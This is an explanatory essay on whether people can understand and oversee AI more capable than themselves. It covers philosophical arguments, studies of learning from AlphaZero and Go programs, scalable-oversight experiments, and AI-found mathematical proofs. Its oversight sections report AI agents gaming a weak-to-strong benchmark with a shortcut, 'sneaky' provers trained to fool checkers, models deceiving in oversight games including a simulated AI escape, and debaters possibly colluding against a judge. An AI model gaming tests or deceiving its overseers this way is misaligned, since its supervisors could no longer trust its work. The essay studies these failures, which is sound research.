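Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who also wrote for the symposium, had a better reason to expect some foresight. He used the name "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" for the claim that people will be unable to make predictions once AI dominates every area in which human superiority used to matter. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and he counted ruling out some futures, or ranking them by likelihood, as prediction even without certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure of the result, but the evidence made Clinton much more likely to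 win than Dole.

Physics rules out many capabilities, even for a superintelligence. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have other strong reasons to think such signals are impossible. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts known since the 1920s, so existing theories may imply further limits that nobody has noticed.

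Computer science sets another kind of limit on what a superintelligence could do. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the input is a short description of an enormous logic circuit, and the task is to work out what the circuit outputs. Anyone could solve it by computing for long enough, but computer scientists have proved that no method for a conventional computer solves every case efficiently, however intelligent its designer. Vinge recalled having suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. He agreed that Nielsen's examples showed otherwise.

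These limits show what a superintelligence cannot do. They are much less help in predicting what it will do, and they rule out almost nothing that people worry about. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch claims that people are universal explainers, which is a more ambitious version of Hanson's view, and he applies the claim to machines too. Participants in an online discussion, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, quote his guess, from *The Beginning of Infinity*, that every AI is a person, "a general-purpose explainer". By "AI" he means a system that really thinks, not a special-purpose program.

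In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Patel's podcast, Deutsch began his argument with hardware. He said the brain is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. He argued that people can overcome those limits because, if somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that machine, or the same technology, to speed up their own thinking.

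The harder question is whether some concepts are beyond people however fast they think. Deutsch reported that the astronomer Martin Rees believes some are. Apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics and people can, and Rees thinks extraterrestrials might likewise comprehend something that people can't, whatever hardware people add to their brains. Deutsch replied that any special part of the brain that made such understanding possible would have to be a computer, taking in electrical and chemical signals and sending others out. An artificial device could calculate the same outputs, he argued, so someone born without that part could use the device instead.

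He also thought that anyone who claims human understanding has a limit should explain it. Almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, and mathematicians believe this because they have a proof. Merely saying that something is beyond human understanding is an argument that would work equally well against anything. He conceded that his own theory was philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong.

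Patel objected that people differ widely in ability. He said that 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, at which people can't find the expiry date on a driver's license or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether the theory of universal explainers wouldn't fail if those people couldn't explain quantum computing.

Deutsch accepted that brain damage can put someone below the threshold, but he argued that defective hardware can't explain the difficulties of almost a quarter of the population. In his view, they lack knowledge and a reason to go through the long process of acquiring it. Someone who would like to speak Mandarin, but never enough to study it, is still capable of learning it. Some of Deutsch's own relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak when they had to migrate to a very alien place. He added that learning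 quantum computing might take much more than learning a language. Someone who thought in terms of pride and fear instead of logic would first have to learn a large part of another civilization.

Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might unconsciously respond to some trait the twins share and so treat them alike. This is the weakest part of his case, because he couldn't say what the trait was and Patel's explanation, that people differ in inborn ability, is simpler.

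Deutsch's claim of universality doesn't depend on that argument, though, because it is compatible with inborn differences in speed and memory. It would fail if some people could never grasp certain ideas even with unlimited time and help, which a test that people take alone in an hour or two doesn't measure. The differences still matter in practice. If understanding a superintelligence's work took ten years of training, a few people would manage it and everyone else would have to trust them.

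Critics in the same online discussion, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, focused on Deutsch's exception for speed and memory. They argued that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and humans don't, so limited memory restricts which theories a person can entertain, and a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. They also argued that nobody can wipe and reload a brain like a computer, so some built-in structure may constrain people permanently.

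Deutsch had granted some of this to Patel, saying that some calculations would take people longer than the age of the universe and that two people can have only so many conversations before they die. This may be a large concession. Suppose, hypothetically, that the full explanation of a superintelligence's discovery ran to ten million pages. Someone who read 50 pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would finish it in a century. A hundred readers could divide the pages and finish in a year, but each would have read only 1% of the explanation.

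The best answer to this is that explanations can be much shorter than the work that produced them. Twain could catch up on 1997 in two days because he could skip nearly everything in between. Students learn in a term what physicists took decades to discover. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's discoveries would also have short explanations, and Deutsch's argument about hardware doesn't settle the question.

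### Cognitive closure

Philosophers call the condition that Rees described "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Colin McGinn used the idea in 1989 to explain why nobody had solved the mind–body problem. He thought that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness. But people know about consciousness through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, and about the brain through the senses, which don't reveal consciousness. He argued that no theory built from either source would reach the property that connects the two. Closure is relative to a kind of mind. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to assume that people can grasp everything.

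In the 1970s Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, on which people can make headway, from mysteries, which stay obscure. He argued that children learn a language from limited evidence because the human mind has an innate structure that suits the task, and that a structure that makes some things easy to learn will put others out of reach. A rat can learn many mazes, but it can't learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction.

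McGinn supplies the kind of explanation Deutsch asks for, but it concerns consciousness and gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence's chip designs or medicines would depend on concepts people cannot grasp. Chomsky's more general argument makes it likely that human understanding has limits, but does not show where they are.

The rats and monkeys in these arguments are also below Hanson's line, because neither can use a general language, a point Sullivan made in the symposium. He compared the differences among minds above the line to those between computers with more or less memory. He wrote that it was purely a matter of belief to suppose that some mind stands above ours as a computer stands above a wristwatch. That is a fair remark about the evidence, but evidence for closure would be hard to find even if closure were real. Nobody could give an example of an idea that people can't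 grasp, because anyone who stated it clearly enough to make the case would have grasped at least part of it.

### Checking, following and seeing why

Some of this disagreement is about what "understand" means. Understanding a claim from a more capable mind could mean checking that it is true, following each step of the reasoning, or seeing why it is true. Even in simple arithmetic, people can do one of these without another. For example, anyone with a calculator can check that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 10,000 without seeing why.

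With a little algebra, a person can also follow a proof that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². If the first n of them add up to n², the next one is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the pattern always continues. A reader can accept every step and still feel that the result is a coincidence. Drawing the numbers as dots makes the reason obvious. One dot is a square, three more dots placed in an L shape around it make a two-by-two square, five more make a three-by-three square, and each later odd number is the number of dots needed for the next L.

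Computers help most with checking, and can certify every line of an AI-found proof before anyone understands why it works. A patient person with a notebook can also follow the steps in principle, and Deutsch's claim of universality is most convincing here. His critics' doubts are mainly about whether people could understand why a proof works. One commenter in the online discussion gave the example of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs produce extremely long numbers. With unlimited paper and time, the commenter could probably calculate one of these numbers but would not understand the result. On this account, understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world and being able to rework it.

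Deutsch had quoted Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. Another comment answered that the pencil helps because the important points end up in Einstein's head, where he can reason further with them. If they stayed on paper, the understanding would belong to Einstein and the pencil together. The same comment described a young child who learns the rules of logic from a simple programming tool. The child can carry out every operation, but doesn't know what they are for and couldn't work out the rules again after forgetting them.

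Still, that child can grow up and see the point, so Deutsch could fairly take the example as a case of missing knowledge. His critics could answer that the child's brain also became more capable, and that adults will not go through a similar stage of development.

People may be able to use work they can't follow if it is much easier to check than to produce, as it often is. For example, a school timetable might involve 60 yes-or-no choices and a long list of rules. The choices have about a billion billion possible combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 36 years to try them all, though cleverer methods are usually far faster. Someone who receives the finished timetable can check it against the rules in minutes without knowing how it was found. Computer scientists use the label NP for problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

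Claims are harder to check when they cover every possible case. The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Adding up a route's legs is enough to check that it is under 1,000 kilometers, but checking that no shorter route exists may be about as hard as finding the best one. Similarly, anyone can run a program and see it give a right answer, but confirming that it has no hidden fault requires considering every input it might receive. A proof can sometimes do this by turning a claim about endless cases into a finite list of steps. However, a proof covers only what someone has stated precisely, so it cannot establish something as vague as "behaves well."

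Some claims have no quick test. Nobody can check today whether a new law will leave a country better off in 20 years, partly because people disagree about what "better off" means.

Some properties of an AI system's successor are easier to check than others. A company can measure the new system's speed in an afternoon, but a claim about how it will behave in untried situations is hard to check because it covers all of them. The checker may also be relying on an adviser with aims of its own, like the prisoner in Vinge's locked house, whose advice would look helpful on inspection. Experiments could measure how often human judges catch such advice.

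### Keeping up by merging with machines

People might also keep up by changing themselves. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge recalled meeting the roboticist Hans Moravec at a conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything Vinge said about the coming change except the word "singularity". Moravec said that those who took part in the change would not find it unintelligible, and that he intended "to ride that curve".

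The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that technological growth would stay finite and would look like a break in history only from people's present, limited point of view. He expected people to become vastly smarter as they merged with their technology, partly through microscopic machines working alongside the neurons in their brains, and so to be able to understand more.

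Vinge partly agreed, telling Orban that the limits of human understanding might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way. In the 1998 email discussion, Michael Lorrey had preferred to call the singularity a horizon, because people who improved themselves would see further too. Vinge accepted the word for someone who had become greater than human.

But if people have to become more than human to follow events, then those who stay as they are will not follow them, as Vinge originally claimed. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his NASA essay, Vinge (1993) worried that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Finney foresaw a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, others hanging back, and others trying to hold society together. One commenter in the discussion of Deutsch accepted that an enhanced future self might understand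 anything, but doubted that this self could come back and explain it to the present one.

Vinge also doubted that the person who merged would survive in any meaningful sense. When he described a mind growing a million or a billion times larger, Kelly said it sounded like birth, and Vinge answered that it was still the end of Kevin Kelly. He compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye, which strongly colors a bathtub and is still visible in a swimming pool. After enough growth, the essence is like a thimbleful in the Atlantic.

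Connecting human brains to computers may take too long to help people keep up with AI. In 1993 Vinge thought that a slow direct link to the brain was feasible, and that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients. He expected a fast link that added to the brain's own pathways to be far harder. Inserting a dense grid of electrodes into a brain "certainly won't do it", he wrote, and he suggested that the grid might have to be present while the brain was developing in the embryo. If so, the first people with a full connection would take about 20 years to grow up, whereas in the growth models discussed above, AI systems produce successors within months. Technology may find a faster route, and ordinary AI assistants already extend what people can do. But someone who relies on an assistant still understands only what they have taken in themselves.

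### Understanding a decision and opposing it

A person can understand a decision and still be unable to do anything about it. For example, a judge might have ten minutes to decide whether to release a defendant on bail. A program recommends detention and explains in plain English that the defendant has two earlier convictions and missed a court date last year. The judge understands the explanation, but to disagree sensibly she needs information it leaves out, such as that the defendant missed the date because he was in hospital. She also needs time to find that out, the authority to overrule the program, and the willingness to take the blame if she releases him and he commits a crime.

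Experience corrects a judge's mistakes unevenly. If she follows a program's recommendation to jail a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come back for his trial. If she rejects it and he disappears, everybody learns that she was wrong. A cautious judge will therefore tend to agree with the program more and more often, whether or not it is right.

If the law allows, a judge who doesn't understand how the program works can still ask for a second assessment or make the prosecutor argue for detention without relying on the program. Legislators who don't understand it can also forbid courts to use it.

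If a superintelligence replaced the program, and Deutsch is right and the judge could understand any explanation it offered, she would still see only the reasons it gave her. To find out what it had left out, she would need another source of facts and enough time to consult that source before ruling.

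## Experiments on learning from and judging more capable AI

Deutsch and Hanson expect that people can learn what a more capable mind knows, provided it can explain itself. Researchers have begun to test this in fields where AI already does better than people. They have also tested whether people can judge a more capable system when its answers may be wrong, which is harder.

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machines as teachers. According to *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), he called a learning system weak if it only gets better at its own task, and strong if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols people can read. An ultra-strong system makes people better at the task than they become by studying examples on their own. People are tested by doing the task themselves afterwards, so feeling that they understand it isn't enough.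 *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI that does research, which is whether scientists taught by the AI can solve problems they couldn't solve before.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, so it may have learned things about chess that no person knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of that knowledge and teach it. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, so a position could contain more or less of it. To find a concept, they took a position in which AlphaZero rated one line of play clearly above another and computed the simplest direction that separated the two lines.

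Most directions in such a large space are useless to a person, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters, described in the published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). A concept had to be teachable, which they tested by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly featured the concept and checking whether this version then chose the stronger version's moves in other such positions. The concept also had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did.

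Four leading grandmasters then worked through puzzles built from the surviving concepts. Each solved some puzzles unaided, studied others with AlphaZero's moves and calculations shown, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 42% | +42 |
| B | 33% | 58% | +25 |
| C | 25% | 42% | +17 |
| D | 38% | 44% | +6 |

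All four grandmasters improved, but the samples were small. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, so if the three stages were equal in length, each percentage comes from 12 or 16 puzzles, player D's gain is a single puzzle, and the four together went from 13 right out of 52 to 24. No comparison group did the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the gain may come from realizing that the puzzles rewarded odd-looking moves. A move counted as correct only if AlphaZero would play it. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where AlphaZero's results are evidence of its good judgment, but in a field without an independent measure of success, the same test would measure only how far people had come to agree with the AI.

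The study is still good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman player's knowledge. The grandmasters had limited time and saw only examples, without verbal explanation. But the teachability filter discarded concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. AlphaZero also had no interests in the lesson and no opportunity to hold anything back, since the researchers chose the examples.

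### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and superhuman programs became available to players in 2017. Lee said the match made him realize he had to study Go more. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how the quality of professional play changed in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021.

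For each human move, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The human move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the human move scores 97.

Scores barely rose between 1950 and 2016, then climbed sharply. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier. Before the programs arrived, the move that first departed from recorded games was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1 points.

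Shin and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that players had simply memorized the programs' moves. Quality rose even among the roughly 60% of human moves that didn't match KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence of moves that nobody had recorded before. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line improved too. These tests don't quite rule out memorization, because a player could have memorized a local pattern and used it in an unfamiliar game, but memorization can't account for much of the improvement.

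This evidence is observational and covers only the first 60 moves of each game, though the timing makes the programs by far the most likely cause of the improvement. The main limit on its relevance to an intelligence explosion is that the professionals learned under favorable conditions. The rules of Go stayed the same, anyone could ask a program about a position as often as they liked, and players could take two years to absorb the answer without penalty. The professionals improved but did not catch up with the programs, and little depended on whether they did.

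### Passing a discovery on

A discovery that one expert understands may still be lost to everyone else. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people would preserve a machine's discovery after the machine was gone. Their 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network whose links were worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links, which most people don't think to do.

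Each group had five successive generations of eight players. In 15 groups all the players were human, and in another 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. The programs practiced on 1,000 networks in the five minutes that people took to try six. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and picked one to learn from, without being told whether it was a person or a program.

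In the all-human groups, one of the 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 groups that started with programs, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and in nine of those groups it lasted to the end. Between 30% and 50% of the people in those 15 groups could describe the strategy in writing.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people will keep using a machine's discovery if it is hard for them to find themselves, easy enough to pass on, and visibly better than what they did before. The discovery they studied, "take losses first", fits into one sentence, so it is very easy to pass on. By contrast, they cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose superhuman predictions had not given biologists new intuitions. People can use these predictions without understanding how AlphaFold makes them.

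### Language models as teachers

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can explain itself in words. Most studies of learning from language models cover material people already know how to teach, such as fractions, so they test how well the models teach, not the limits of human understanding. Whether pupils learn depends largely on what they ask the model for.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead. The first test had five questions, so the initial gain was about a third of a question per student.

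Students who mostly asked the chatbot to explain things did better than the comparison group on both tests. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but had no advantage when they wrote one unaided a week later. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so existing differences between them may explain some of these results.

Other experiments found that people did worse on their own after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who never had the assistant. Liu and colleagues suspected that their rules for excluding participants had left weaker people in the AI group, so they repeated the experiment with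 a test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%. In this second experiment, people who said they had used the AI for direct answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI.

An earlier, larger trial with about 1,000 high-school students, summarized in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), showed the same reversal. Practice scores rose 48% with unrestricted use of GPT-4, but scores on a later exam without it fell 17%.

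*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* comes closest to Michie's test. Participants tried to learn a strategy for choosing the most informative examples, practicing on electrical circuits and then trying to apply it to two related kinds of problem. Some had to work out the strategy themselves, some read explanations generated by a language model, and some read short explanations by experts. The language model's explanations were not enough to teach the strategy. The study dates from 2025, and newer models may produce better explanations.

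People who fall behind an AI system will usually be short of time, and so most tempted to just ask for the answer. Even if Deutsch is right that people could understand any explanation, many will not read it.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

A pupil learning chess from AlphaZero can assume that it is right, but someone supervising a new AI system can't assume that it is right or even trying to be. In scalable oversight, people or weaker AI systems supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Many experiments on scalable oversight use a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman system, so that the experimenters can check every answer.

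In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. They then had it label new examples and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model had already learned a great deal from its general training, so they hoped the labels would show it which task to do without teaching it to copy the mistakes.

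"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured success by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% when trained on the small model's labels instead, it has recovered half of the gap.

On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from four years earlier. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for reward modeling, which is predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, though that task is the closest to how companies shape their models' behavior.

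Burns and colleagues pointed out two reasons real superhuman models might be harder to supervise than GPT-4 was. First, such models will probably be very good at predicting human judgment and could learn to imitate its errors, whereas GPT-4 had probably learned little about how a small model errs. Second, GPT-4's training data included many examples of people doing the tasks well, but no such examples exist for abilities that no human has.

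The newest result is much better, but it comes from models that were tiny by 2026 standards. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had released, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

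The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of math questions, the most common answer to a question was often correct, and the agents used this to predict the labels without the weak supervisor. The researchers could recognize this as a shortcut because they knew the answers and what a real solution would look like. With a superhuman model on a new problem, there would be no answer key, so nobody could calculate the share of the gap recovered. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing tests that AI agents can't game, so people would do less of the research and more of the judging.

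### Debate before a weaker judge

Another approach is to have AI systems argue in front of the judge. If one system gives a wrong answer, another can point out the mistake, and the judge only has to decide who is right. This depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

Early results on debate were mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped in experiments where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, but helped less when the judge could see everything. Some of the gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting the evidence rather than from the judge reasoning better about it.

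Elasky and colleagues tested the case where the judge sees everything. A stronger model answered a coding problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, both argued their case, and a weaker model decided whether it was right. For comparison, another judge heard only from the model that gave the answer. They scored judges equally on recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones.

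Debate improved the scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no real difference in the other two. Where it helped, the main benefit was a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in the share of wrong answers that judges accepted. The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In the three successes, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, treating the critic's opinion as testimony to weigh instead of a claim to test. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

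Human judges may be prone to the same lapse, but this experiment didn't include any. It also used only problems whose answers a computer could check, and in the coding pairings the judges on their own solved only about 9 to 13 percentage points fewer problems than the debaters. It is still unknown whether debate would help with questions such as whether a new law is wise or an experiment is worth running.

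### Solutions a weaker checker can follow

How hard an AI's work is to judge also depends on how clearly the AI sets it out. Training a model only to reach correct answers can make its reasoning harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by training models to write legible solutions, meaning ones that are clear and easy to check.

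The training involves a small model, the verifier, and a larger one, the prover. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts its solution, provided the solution is correct when it plays the "helpful" role or wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. Training repeats over several rounds, so the verifier keeps learning from the latest attempts to fool it.

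The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. As training went on, people with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small model had checked solutions during training. This is encouraging because it would be impractical to have people check every solution during training.

The helpful prover, which was trained for legibility, ended up less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. A company in a race would have to accept somewhat worse results to get work that its staff could check, and Vinge's point about competitors applies to that tradeoff too.

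People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its training went on. Training that makes good reasoning easier to follow can also make bad reasoning more convincing. Clear writing therefore helps people only if the system producing it aims to lead them to the truth, or if they have another way to tell when it doesn't. In the experiment, the researchers knew which prover was the sneaky one.

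### What happens as the gap widens

All of these methods might work when the supervisor is slightly weaker and fail when it is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly success declines, using Elo ratings. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference. If the opponent's rating is d points higher, the weaker player's expected score is

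1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(400/400) is 10, so the expected score is 1/11, or about 9%.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

The gap between two systems in a particular contest may differ from the gap in their general ability. Some tasks favor the supervisor, as checking a timetable is easier than making one. Engels and colleagues therefore had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other, and rated the models separately in each role. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised system were 400 points above the supervisor in general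 ability.

The estimate was 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a liar; 10.0% for finding a flaw that a model had deliberately put into a program; and 9.4% for a simulated attempt to stop an AI from escaping its developers. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four figures fall further as the gap grows.

Those estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted system for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so small steps help only on tasks where the supervisor starts with an advantage. Suppose a task favors supervisors so much that one has an even chance against a system 400 points above it, and general ability counts equally for both sides. A single 400-point step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two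 200-point steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, and three smaller steps succeed about 56% of the time together. On a task that favors neither side, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. The researchers observed only single games and calculated the results of the nested version from fitted lines. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were playing simple games and deceived only because they were instructed to. For debate, the researchers assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, though capable systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. Still, the decline as the capability gap widens is what one would expect.

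The experiments also give the judge one answer at a time. A method that lets someone judge one difficult answer well may be of little use if answers arrive much faster than they can judge them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research would generate. It also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

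Engels and colleagues suggest one way to relate oversight to the speed of AI development. If every round of oversight carries the same independent risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls by the same proportion each round. With a risk of 1% per round, it falls to about half after 69 rounds. That would take 69 years at one new generation a year, but about two years and eight months at one every two weeks, as in the later stages of the earlier example with human reviewers.

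## Mathematics in 2026: can people follow proofs found by AI?

Unsolved problems have no answer key like those in the oversight experiments, but a computer can check a mathematical proof even if no person has followed it. During 2026, AI systems surpassed human experts in mathematics and settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Mathematics is therefore the clearest case so far of people trying to understand work that they know is correct but could not have produced themselves.

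### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Most of this checking uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can test them. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses it mainly because it comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have already verified. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and the steps before it, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

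The kernel can confirm only that the code proves the statement written in it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about AI-generated code. Does the statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it? Does the code compile (can Lean process all of it without errors)? Does the code prove that exact statement? Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

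Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that made the statement easier than the real theorem would be worse, because the kernel could then accept a valid proof of the wrong thing. Some statements are also long. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, took more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib already contained. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

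### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The number of primes up to n is very close to the number expected if each whole number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. According to the hypothesis, the error in this estimate never grows much beyond the square root of n. Up to one million, for example, the estimate is about 78,628 primes and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130, well below the square root of 1,000. Riemann connected these errors to the points where the zeta function equals zero, and the hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that all the zeros that matter lie on one line.

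Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. In August, after an Anthropic model had made progress on a related question about primes, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. In October OpenAI published a proof that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line. Until then, mathematicians had not been able to rule out distances approaching 1/2. The proof of the full hypothesis appeared on 20 November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

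Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he started in earnest on 6 October, made the decisive breakthrough on 15 November and reached a more general version of the hypothesis the next day. He chose the approach, which adapts Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced this technique with a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He added in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary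 of them "might make zero sense".

Alpöge published only Lean code, 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, with no ordinary paper. He had said that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the figure a joke and conceded that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after working through Buzzard's four questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in Mathlib, and the official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never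 to accept a proof of a false statement, as long as the standard axioms of set theory are sound.

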